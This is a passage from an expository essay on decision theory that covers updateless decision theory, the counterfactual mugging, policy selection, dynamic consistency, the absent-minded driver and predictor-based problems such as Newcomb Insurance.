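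The essay describes other limits. Finding useful mappings can be arbitrarily difficult, and agents who differ in their ability to find them may legitimately make different choices. The method also fails against an opponent who rewards the agent for choosing her second-best option.

The comparison with the default raises a further difficulty. The calculation above assumed that a real simulator would foresee two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty. But under CDT, the value of taking both boxes depends on how confident the agent is that the opaque box is full. If she knows that she is a one-boxer and that the simulator is perfect, she is certain that it is full. CDT then values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at no more than $1,000,000. On a literal reading of the four steps, she would keep the default and take both boxes, so she would act on her second thoughts after all.

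The same thing happens with clear boxes as soon as she sees the million. The essay clearly intends her to take one box when a simulator predicts her, so she can't use her current confidence that the box is full to value the default. She must either suppose that the simulator would have foreseen her taking both boxes, or compare her options using the beliefs she had before she knew anything about the box.

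## Choosing a whole policy before any observation

An agent who can see that a box is full can still compare her options using the beliefs she had before she looked. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she does this for every decision. She finds the policy that does best on average according to her prior beliefs, then takes the action it assigns to her observation.

### Dai's algorithm

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X that records everything it remembers and perceives, and it must choose an output Y. Dai considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X would then receive Y, and so would a program that runs a different but logically equivalent algorithm. This is how the calculation accounts for an accurate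 predictor. Dai treats the physical world as a program too, with S running somewhere inside it.

The agent doesn't know which program her world is, so she starts with a list of candidates. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the rule for choosing. Let E be one complete account of how all the candidate programs run, and let U(E) be its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In Dai's original version, UDT1, the agent picks the output Y with the highest value of

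EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over every possible E. In his corrected version, UDT1.1, she evaluates whole policies. M(f, E) is now the probability of E if she follows policy f, and she looks for the policy with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

She then performs f(X), the act that this policy assigns to her observation.

Neither formula has the agent discard the possibilities that her observation has ruled out. In UDT1 she uses the observation only to identify which output she is choosing, and in UDT1.1 she consults it only after she has chosen a policy.

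Most of the difficulty is in M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". He leaves open how to build one. It has to serve much the same purpose as FDT's logical counterfactuals.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett describes an agent who selects policies using a purely causal model of the world, with separate variables for her policy and her act. Her policy causes both her act and the predictor's forecast, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. One objection is that people can choose only acts, not policies. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act, so anyone who is free to choose the acts is free to choose the policy. This reply is not quite enough, because when the time comes to act, the agent chooses only one of those acts, and a two-boxer will say that by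 then the forecast no longer depends on her choice.

### Learning without updating

Dai uses an example to show that an agent who never updates can still learn. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. The best policy is to say 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 5/9 after one white ball, which are the probabilities an agent would reach by updating on what she had seen.

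They match because what she says after a red ball affects her score only in the branches where she has drawn a red ball. More generally, suppose that her policy has no influence on what she observes, and that her payoff in each branch depends only on what she does in that branch. Writing x for an observation, we then have

EU(f) = Σ P(x) × EU(f(x) | x)

She can maximize the sum by maximizing each term, and P(x) doesn't affect which act is best within a term. So she does what an updating agent would do. Their choices can differ only if one of the assumptions fails, for instance because her payoff after one observation depends on what she would have done after another.

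### The counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to five months before Dai's post. An agent meets a predictor she knows to be honest. He has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on tails. She hears about the game only now, and she will never meet him again.

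| Policy on tails | If heads | If tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains her nothing. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse, although either would have committed to paying if she had learned of the game early enough. Nesov suggests a contract under which she would lose $1,000 to a third party if she refused. A UDT agent pays without a contract. An FDT agent also pays, because her formula doesn't require her to rule out heads when she sees tails.

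The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If his forecasts are right with probability p, paying averages 5,000p − 50 dollars and refusing averages 5,000(1 − p) dollars, so paying is the better policy whenever p is above 0.505.

### Why separate choices can clash

In the mugging, only the response to tails matters, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree. In February 2010 Dai published an example in which they differ. Someone copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees her own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

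Under UDT1, the copy who sees "1" considers what follows from picking each letter. If her mathematical intuition implies that the other copy will pick the same letter she does, she expects nothing from either letter. If it implies that the other copy will pick the opposite letter, she expects $10 from either, so she may as well pick A. But the other copy reasons the same way about "2" and also picks A, so they get nothing.

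A UDT1.1 agent puts her number aside and compares the four policies:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two of the policies are equally good. Since the copies run the same algorithm, they choose the same one, and each then takes the action it assigns to her number. A UDT1 agent would also succeed if she were given the intuition that copy 1 will pick A and copy 2 will pick B, but only because someone else had solved the problem for her.

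Choosing separately for each observation can also go wrong when there are no ties. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result, and she may take $10 or $20. She gets nothing if he predicts that she would have chosen differently on the other result. The best policy is to take $20 either way. But if she chooses for each result separately, and thinks there is a probability r that she would take $10 on the other one, then taking $10 has an expected value of 10r dollars and taking $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − r). She therefore takes $10 if r is above 2/3. If r is above 2/3 whichever result she sees, she will always take $10.

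*UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a 2024 essay, explains such failures by treating the agent's responses to different observations as moves by different players who all want the same thing. If two of them are both taking $10, neither can do better by switching alone, even though they share a goal and would both do better by switching together. Choosing the whole policy at once avoids this problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to select policies, but they think this matters only in dilemmas with several agents, "so far as we can tell". Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the $10 and $20 example has one agent and one predictor. The claim is more plausible if the agent's response to the side of the coin she didn't see counts as a second agent she has to coordinate with.

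### A thousand volunteers

Ties also matter in a volunteer's dilemma published by loops in November 2026, where one of 1,000 numbered agents must give up $1 for the others to get $1,000,000 each.

In a simpler version, the agents have no serial numbers and no way to randomise, so they all see the same thing and do the same thing. If everyone volunteers, each loses $1, and if nobody does, each gets nothing, so nobody should volunteer. Numbering the agents lets a policy assign different acts to different agents, while the payoffs stay the same. A policy with a single volunteer is worth (999 × $1,000,000 − $1) / 1,000, or almost $999,000, to each agent before she knows her number.

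The agents must all settle on the same one of the 1,000 such policies before they look at their numbers. Otherwise an agent could break the tie in her own favour by choosing a policy under which somebody else volunteers. If they all did that, nobody would volunteer and they would all get nothing.

Gurkenglas, a commenter on the essay, doubts that a good decision theory must be able to pick one of several equally good options, and suggests tossing a coin. If the agents could randomise independently, each would do best to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, and they would average about $992,000. That is $7,000 less than with a designated volunteer, because usually several agents volunteer and very occasionally none do.

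The volunteer does badly. As loops points out, the theory takes into account only the average over the numbers an agent might have had, not fairness to the volunteer. An agent who already knew her number, and knew that the tie would go against her, would not want to commit to FDT.

### The cost of searching every policy

In both of these examples, the good policies are few enough to find by inspection, but in general the search is infeasible. According to *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, an agent who makes one of |O| possible observations at each of n steps, and has |A| possible acts, must compare roughly |A| to the power of |O|ⁿ policies. With only two observations, two acts and ten steps, she could face any of 1,023 histories before the end, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

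No shortcut works in general, because a predictor could reward one exact policy and punish every other. Dai describes the exhaustive search as a simplification and expects a real agent to use something cleverer. Such an agent would need to know in advance what kinds of predictors she is likely to meet and what they respond to. The essay criticizes discussions of UDT for tending to put all this knowledge into the prior without explaining where it comes from.

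### Who collects the benefit

The hitchhiker who pays at the cash machine is the same woman whose life the driver saved, and the agent who leaves $1,000 beside a full box goes home with the million. Both give something up at the end, but each is better off than she would probably have been as someone who refused. The mugged agent, however, is $100 poorer after tails than a refuser would be after the same toss, and she gets nothing in return because only her counterpart in the heads branch gains.

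*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* makes a related distinction between "retrocausal" effects, where a predictor has acted earlier on a forecast of what the agent will do, and "acausal" effects on branches that she isn't in. (Neither term implies that she physically changes the past or another world.) UDT treats the two alike because it counts every branch at its prior weight, but someone could consistently accept a loss in retrocausal cases and not in acausal ones. Gauthier's test has this result. Under it, the hitchhiker should pay, but an agent who resolved before the toss to pay should abandon her resolution after tails, because keeping it leaves her with −$100 and she would have had $0 without it.

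The volunteer's dilemma is different again. The people who benefit are real, but the volunteer is not among them, and loops assumes that each agent cares only about her own payoff.

In ordinary life, people who accept a loss in one branch for the sake of another usually expect to be in both eventually. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* gives an example from One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a party game in which the players have secret roles and some must lie about them. Scott Garrabrant refuses to answer any question about which side he is on. When he is a villager, he gives up a chance to clear himself. But if he answered whenever he was a villager, his silence as a werewolf would reveal his role. A regular player gets both roles, so he receives the benefit himself in other games. Nesov rules this out by specifying that the offer is made only once.

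### Arguments for paying the mugger

The main argument for paying is that the policy has an expected value of $4,950. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) presents this argument from the agent's standpoint. Her decision affects the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight, so she gains overall by agreeing to pay. Learning that she is in the tails universe doesn't change this, because she is choosing for both.

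A commenter on Nesov's post asks the reader to imagine that the coin lands heads. The predictor apologises to the agent and says he would have given her $10,000, but he worked out that she would have refused to pay him $100 on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that if she wants to be that sort of person, she had better pay when the coin lands tails. Parfit's objection to Gauthier, that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it is irrational, applies to this argument.

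Another commenter offers a more familiar case, in which a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets are left, one of which must win, and the agent is out. Her friend Bob buys one for her with his own money, and it loses. Most people would still pay Bob back. But as others replied, she has a friendship to maintain and wants Bob to do the same again. Bob would also have given her any winnings whether or not he expected her to repay him. The case gives some support for paying the predictor, because it shows that people honour a good bet made on their behalf, though the predictor, unlike Bob, has lost nothing.

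A symmetrical version of the mugging looks more powerful, but someone can pay in that version and still refuse in the original, where only heads brings any money. In the symmetrical version, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and one who never pays is certain to gain nothing. Because the benefit reaches the agent in whichever branch she is in, even an EDT agent may pay, if she thinks her response to heads is good evidence of how she would have responded to tails.

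There is also a reason to pay that an act-level theorist could accept. If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent in detail, she may be unable to tell whether she is the simulation. Let s be the probability that she is, and suppose that as the simulation she would want the real agent to get the money. Paying is then worth 10,000s − 100(1 − s) dollars, which is positive if s is above about 1%. The benefit is an ordinary consequence of her act. This reason doesn't apply if the predictor uses a cruder method or she can tell that she is real.

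Barnett shows that an agent should not always act as if she had made a commitment she would have wanted to make. Suppose someone can join a gym for $600 and would get $550 worth of use from it. If she preregistered last year, she gets $100 off, but she can't remember whether she did. Joining gains her $50 if she preregistered and loses her $50 if she didn't, so she should join only if she probably did. It would have been sensible last year to preregister and commit to joining, but that is no reason to behave now as though she had. The gym gives its discount only to people who filled in the form, whereas the predictor in the mugging responds to what the agent would do, whether or not she ever made a commitment. A defender of paying therefore needs this fact about the predictor as well as the claim that the agent would have wanted to bind herself to pay.

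*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that paying would seem less absurd if people stopped presenting it as a conclusion of decision theory. (LessWrong is the web forum where Nesov and Dai published their posts.) Instead, the agent would have a separate reason to cooperate with her past self, who would have wanted her to pay. This reframing keeps the same recommendations and makes them easier to accept, but it gives up the claim that an agent who refuses has miscalculated. She might have calculated correctly and not care what her past self would have wanted.

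### Predictors who reward refusal

A commenter on Nesov's post, Caspian, imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would refuse the mugger. Suppose she is sure to meet one of the two, and her prior probability of meeting No-mega is a. A policy of paying the mugger is worth 4,950(1 − a) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000a dollars, so paying is better only if a is below about 0.33.

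A UDT agent can't ignore No-mega just because she has met the mugger instead, since she isn't allowed to dismiss a branch on the grounds that she turned out not to be in it. She can say that No-mega was always much less likely than the mugger, or that predictors who reward refusing and predictors who reward paying roughly cancel out. Either way, whether she should give the mugger $100 depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet someone else.

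Other commenters proposed a version with higher stakes, in which the predictor would have revealed how to build a safe artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but asks the agent to murder fifteen people if it lands tails. One reply was that anyone who seems to face this request has more likely gone insane than met such a predictor. That is a good reason not to act in practice, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do if she is sane and the offer is real. The expected-value argument has the same form as before, but far fewer people will want to follow it when the coin has landed tails and following it means murdering fifteen people.

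### Does the other branch have to be real?

The simplest objection to paying is that the coin landed tails, so nobody will receive $10,000 whatever the agent does. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of 0.5 in the calculation comes from. That figure is right for someone who hears about the game before the toss, but the agent hears about it afterwards, and by then her probability for heads is zero.

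Some people answer that the heads branch does exist. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both results of a suitable coin toss occur, and the agent who pays makes someone very like her $10,000 richer. In a postscript, Nesov blocks this answer by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in the overwhelming majority of worlds, so that almost no counterpart receives the money. This leaves little reason to pay for the sake of real people elsewhere, but it doesn't weaken the reason based on the agent's prior uncertainty, since she still couldn't have known how the coin would land.

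Dai's version of the theory allows a different answer. His agent starts with preferences about how a whole set of programs should run, and the "probability" of each program may measure how much she cares about it. If she cares about the heads program as much as the tails program, she pays because paying gets her more of what she wants. Dai suggests assuming by default that every mathematical structure exists physically, as the physicist Max Tegmark hypothesizes, but he adds that an agent might care about such structures whether or not they exist. An agent who cares only about what happens in the actual world has no such reason to pay, and her preferences are not inconsistent.

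The objection is strongest when mathematics determines the result. Suppose the predictor looks up a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is odd, he asks the agent for $100. If it is even, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay on odd. The digit is odd. Before she learned this, she gave each possibility a probability of 0.5, so a policy of paying was worth $4,950 to her, just as with the coin. But although a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, this digit could never have been even, and it is odd everywhere in Tegmark's multiverse.

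A defender can correctly reply that the agent's uncertainty was the same in both cases, and that she would have been equally glad to bind herself. But this defence requires her to ignore more than her observations. If she can calculate the digit before choosing a policy, she will find that it is odd, give the even branch no weight and refuse to pay. To pay, she has to choose her policy as though she hadn't done the calculation. Yet she can't ignore all her calculations, because comparing policies requires calculation. She must work out some mathematical facts and treat others as open, and Dai's formula doesn't specify which.

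## Does rationality require dynamic consistency?

An agent who pays the predictor after tails does so because paying was the best policy before the toss. Many defenders of policy-level theories think this earlier judgement should prevail because, they argue, if it was rational to adopt a plan, it must be rational to carry it out. CDT and EDT both violate this rule, so if rationality does require it, that is an objection to both theories.

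### Choosable and implementable plans

Schwarz gives the rule a precise form in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which discusses two chapters of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). A plan specifies an act for each choice the agent will face. It is *rationally choosable* if she could rationally pick it in a hypothetical problem where her options are all the possible plans and she is sure to follow the one she picks. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each choice, she could rationally do what the plan specifies. Dynamic consistency is then the following principle:

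*A plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable.*

If a choosable plan isn't implementable, the agent can't rationally carry out her own best strategy. If an implementable plan isn't choosable, she can make a series of rational choices that add up to a bad strategy. Both problems arise for a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT. While she is still in the desert, the plan to pay is choosable but not implementable, and the plan to refuse is implementable but not choosable.

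Many writers instead require that the rest of a choosable plan remain choosable at every later point, provided the agent has carried out the earlier parts. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, doesn't understand why they focus on this requirement. It concerns how the agent should regard a plan when she is halfway through it, even if she should never have started.

The principle needs some conditions. Schwarz assumes that the agent's basic desires stay the same, that she updates her beliefs by conditioning on what she learns, and that she knows she will do this and will choose rationally. Without the first condition, inconsistency is easy to explain. The economist Robert Strotz studied this kind of inconsistency in 1955. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. After 30 days, she will want to abandon her plan to wait, although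 she has learned nothing new. According to Wakker's *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (1997), Strotz suggested that such a person couldn't keep to her original plan without a device that bound her to it.

The hitchhiker meets all of Schwarz's conditions. She wants the same things throughout, and she updates in the normal way when she arrives in the city. This would usually be enough for her to act as she planned. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a theorem about agents who choose after receiving a signal that depends only on the state of the world. An agent's preferences before and after the signal are dynamically consistent if and only if one can represent her as a Bayesian with some view of how likely each signal is in each state. That view may be mistaken, so a consistent agent can still be badly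 wrong about the world. Cases with a predictor fall outside this setting, because whether the agent sees a full box or arrives in the city depends on how she would respond.

### The absent-minded driver

Plans and acts can also conflict when there is no predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning her journey home. She gets 0 if she leaves the motorway at the first junction, 4 if she leaves at the second and gets home, and 1 if she passes both and spends the night in a motel. The junctions look alike, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another.

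Any plan therefore has to treat both junctions in the same way. If she always leaves, she gets 0, and if she always continues, she gets 1. She can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability p at each junction, she averages

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose she has adopted this plan and reaches a junction. She always gets to the first junction and gets to the second two-thirds of the time, so her probability of being at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If she picks a new p for this junction and any later one, she expects

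0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (p + 4(1 − p)) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. The same calculation gives 1.6 for her original plan, so she appears to gain 0.2 by revising it. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction averages 1 over the whole journey, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

The driver's tastes haven't changed, and she knew in the bar that she would reach a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein find her wish to change her plan paradoxical because she can't follow two ordinary principles of rationality at once. One is that nobody needs to revisit a good plan unless her information or tastes have changed. The other is that an agent should always maximise her expected payoff given what she now believes.

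Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the junction she is at, and must take her behaviour at the other one as fixed. Suppose she plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction. If she is at the first, leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If she is at the second, leaving is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1. The probability that she is at the first is 0.6 and that she is at the second is 0.4, so continuing and leaving both have an expected value of 1.6, and she gains nothing by departing from her plan.

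In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) note that several other responses rescue the plan in a similar way, by restricting what the driver controls or when she may reconsider. They see no compelling reason to accept such restrictions. If she changes her mind at this junction, why should she expect to behave differently at the next, where everything will look the same? Barton Lipman described an approach in which she assumes that her current decision will also apply at any later junction. The only stable strategy is then to leave with probability 5/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19.

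A later paper, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), relates the question of control to the main decision theories. An EDT agent decides for every junction she can't tell apart from the present one, whereas a CDT agent decides only for the junction she is at. For both agents, the paper recommends judging an act by its effect on the payoff the agent expected in advance. One advantage is that she then needs no beliefs about where she would be in situations her strategy gives her no chance of reaching.

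Schwarz mentions the driver as an example of beliefs changing in an unusual way, and he doesn't expect dynamic consistency in such cases. That seems reasonable, since forgetting is a misfortune that no decision theory can fix. But the case shows that we can't tell whether an agent is dynamically consistent until we settle what she controls when she decides. The same issue arises for agents with perfect memories.

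### Why not just pay?

The simplest argument for requiring dynamic consistency starts from the hitchhiker's willingness to bind herself. In the desert, she would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay. Joe Carlsmith, quoted in DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency*, asks why she shouldn't skip the expensive bomb and just pay. Act-level theorists approve of setting up the bomb and of paying once it is in place. It seems odd for them to call the same payment irrational without a bomb, especially since she would save the cost of the device.

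A theory concerned with consequences treats the decision about the bomb differently from the decision to pay at the cash machine because their consequences differ. Like any binding before the forecast, the bomb helps to get her rescued, whereas paying at the cash machine comes too late to do so. The bomb also gives her a new reason to pay, since she would otherwise lose her arm.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but some of the oddity remains. The hitchhiker can see in the desert that she would be better off if she were someone who paid without a bomb, and only her own standard of rationality prevents her from being that person. An agent who must spend money to protect herself from her own later reasoning has some reason to wonder whether that reasoning is correct.

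### The successor that CDT would choose

The same thought applies to agents that could replace their decision theory entirely. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that a causal decision theorist would rewrite its own source code to avoid using CDT in Newcomb's problem, but would still take both boxes if it faced the problem before doing so. If CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, it seems strange that a rational agent would want to get rid of it.

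Suppose an agent can rewrite her decision procedure at noon on Monday, and will face two Newcomb predictors later in the week. The first scanned her on Sunday and has already either filled his box or left it empty. The second will scan her on Tuesday. If her new procedure takes one box from the second predictor, her average winnings from him rise from $11,000 to $990,000. If it also takes one box from the first, she loses $1,000 whatever he has done. She therefore writes a procedure that takes one box from the predictor who will scan her on Tuesday and both boxes from the one who scanned her on Sunday.

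This is true even if the first predictor foresaw on Sunday exactly what she would write on Monday, in which case his box will usually be empty. The successor to CDT, sometimes called "Son of CDT", therefore differs from FDT and UDT. It takes account of a forecast's dependence on it only if the forecast was made after the rewrite. An EDT agent's successor would have a similar limitation. If the agent had already seen that both boxes were full before the rewrite, she would want her new procedure to take both.

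So the argument doesn't support the policy-level theories as directly as it first appears to. It is also doubtful that wanting to replace a theory shows the theory is false. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that any theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people just for using the rival. If an agent expected to meet someone who paid every follower of CDT a million dollars, FDT would probably advise her to adopt CDT. A better complaint against CDT is that it recommends its own replacement in problems where the predictor cares only about what the agent does, not how she decides. Causal decision theorists accept that Newcomb's problem fits this description and still think the predictor rewards irrational acts.

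### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed tries to show that CDT fails by its own standards. In a review of Ahmed's book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) explains that the argument begins with a principle that seems to lie behind two-boxing: an act is irrational if the agent knows some identifiable alternative would have left her better off. Ahmed thinks anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences. He then describes a problem in which a CDT agent violates the principle for sequences.

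In Newcomb Insurance, the clear box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. She is almost certain that he has foreseen her choice. After choosing, but before opening the box, she must bet on whether he was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are as follows:

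| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent first works out how she will bet. If she thinks the predictor was right with probability q, betting on him is worth 100q − 75 dollars and betting against him is worth 75 − 100q, so she should bet on him if q is above 0.75. She is nearly certain that he was right, so she knows she will bet on him. Her first choice then depends on what she thinks he expected. If she is confident that he expected one-boxing, she expects to gain $125 from taking one box and $25 from taking both. If she is confident that he expected two-boxing, she expects to gain $25 from taking both boxes and lose $75 from taking one.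 CDT appears to allow either choice, as long as she bets on the predictor afterwards.

But the fourth row beats the first in both columns, and the second row beats the third. Whichever permitted sequence she follows, she knows that another would have been better. If she takes both boxes, she gets $25 when she could have guaranteed herself $75.

Schwarz replies that the principle is plausible only for things the agent can control. When she chooses between the boxes, she can't also choose her later bet, which she should treat like the act of another person. If two prisoners both confess, each would have been better off if the other had stayed silent, but neither could have brought that about. Weirich similarly distinguishes an agent's direct control over her present options from her indirect control over a sequence.

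That is a good defence of the individual choices, but it leads to a strange result. CDT recommends betting against the predictor if the agent makes both decisions at once, but betting on him if she chooses her boxes first and bets afterwards, even though nothing relevant happens in between. An EDT agent takes one box and bets on the predictor in both cases, because she doesn't think dominance matters when the predictor's forecast is correlated with her choice.

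Schwarz adds a coin to the problem to sharpen the conflict. The agent may toss it to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. If she could settle on a whole plan, one-boxing would not be stable, because as soon as she became confident of doing it she would want to take both boxes and bet against the predictor. The only plan she could rationally choose would be to toss the coin and bet against him. This is worth $125 if the box is full and $25 if it is empty. The two cases are equally likely, so the plan averages $75.

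If she decides in two steps, Schwarz thinks she should take one box and bet on the predictor, which brings her $125. (He favours a version of CDT that requires the best ratifiable option. A version that allows any ratifiable option would also let her carry out the plan with the coin.) So she gets $50 more when she can't control her later choice, and she should refuse any offer of a way to bind herself. Control over the whole plan lets her gain more from whatever is in the box, but it also makes the box less likely to be full.

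The example shows that being inconsistent doesn't always make an agent worse off. It is less useful as a general argument against consistency, because an EDT agent gets $125 with or without the power to bind herself. That power harms a CDT agent only because, following CDT, she wouldn't use it to take one box.

### A seller who can predict the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed a problem in which, unlike in Newcomb Insurance, someone takes money from the agent. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. His prediction is accurate with probability 0.75.

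If she buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so she loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons differently. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy the first box and the second, and p₀ her probability that he expected her to buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of at least 0.5. That box appears to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to her, and she buys it. (Spencer and Wells's Frustrater exploits the same reasoning.)

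Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays him $0.20. She can't bind herself to refuse the boxes. If she follows CDT, she knows that she will buy one on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty, so she expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 instead. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

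In Newcomb's problem, an act-level theorist can explain why the agent's judgement changes. A CDT agent's judgement changes once the forecast has been made, and an EDT agent's changes on seeing the clear boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that inconsistencies of this kind don't count heavily against a theory. But in their own case, no event between Monday and Tuesday explains the change. The agent's judgement changes only because CDT treats a choice differently when it becomes the present one. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed similarly blames CDT's losses on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering.

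Unpredictability would protect the agent only if she were completely unpredictable. Suppose the seller is right only 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in each box he expects her to leave. A CDT agent still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while the seller pays out an average of 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 for each dollar he takes. People are generally easier to predict than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Tossing a coin may not help, since the seller might see her toss it and empty the boxes.

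Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that this version of CDT relies on the agent's beliefs before she deliberates. He thinks she should choose only ratifiable acts, and since buying either box is not ratifiable, she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she has an even chance of picking the full box. That chance is worth $0.50 on average, so she has no reason to pay on Monday. If he can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box. That may well be right, but CDT doesn't supply that judgement.

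He finds another case, from Dmitri Gallow, more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a bill for $100 in the one before. Suppose she takes A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, A is empty and B contains $100. If he expected her to swap, A contains the bill and B is empty. In either case, swapping costs $60 and leaves her with a box worth $100 more, so a CDT agent swaps. She ends up with an empty box and is down $60. An EDT agent keeps her first box and loses nothing.

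Here the advice to swap is stable, so Schwarz can't reject it for the reason he rejects buying a box. He answers that the predictor treated the two agents differently, putting nothing in the EDT agent's first box and a bill in the CDT agent's. That is correct, but it is the usual reply to complaints about Newcomb's problem, and it won't persuade anyone who found it unconvincing there.

These losses less clearly support a separate requirement of consistency. In the seller's case, the agent's mistake seems to be buying a box on Tuesday. If she knew she would buy one, paying $0.20 on Monday to prevent it would be sensible, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that even an EDT agent would pay if she expected to follow CDT the next day. They also consider a modified theory, "policy-CDT", under which she acts on the plan she would have bound herself to on Monday. This agent refuses to pay the $0.20.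 But if the seller offers her the boxes with no earlier choice to plan from, she still buys one and loses $0.25 on average, so making her consistent removes the certain loss without removing its cause.

### One person at a time

Some philosophers reject the requirement altogether. DiGiovanni does so by appealing to time-slice rationality, an idea he takes from Brian Hedden (2015). On this view, the agent now and the agent an hour ago are different decision-makers for the purposes of rational choice. They usually want the same things, but they have different evidence, and neither has a privileged point of view. Each should do what is best from her own point of view. If their choices together lead to a loss, neither could have entirely prevented it, and neither was necessarily irrational.

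On this view, Carlsmith's question about the hitchhiker has an easy answer. DiGiovanni imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who wants her daughter to survive as much as the daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. It would be strange to ask why the mother doesn't just burn it. The hitchhiker in the city is in the same position as her mother, because her own survival is already assured.

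The comparison leaves out the driver's forecast. He rescued the agent because of what he expected *her* to do in the city, and he made no forecast about her mother. If he had offered the lift only because he expected the mother to burn the money, a policy-level theorist would want to know how he had reached that expectation, and might well say that the mother should burn it.

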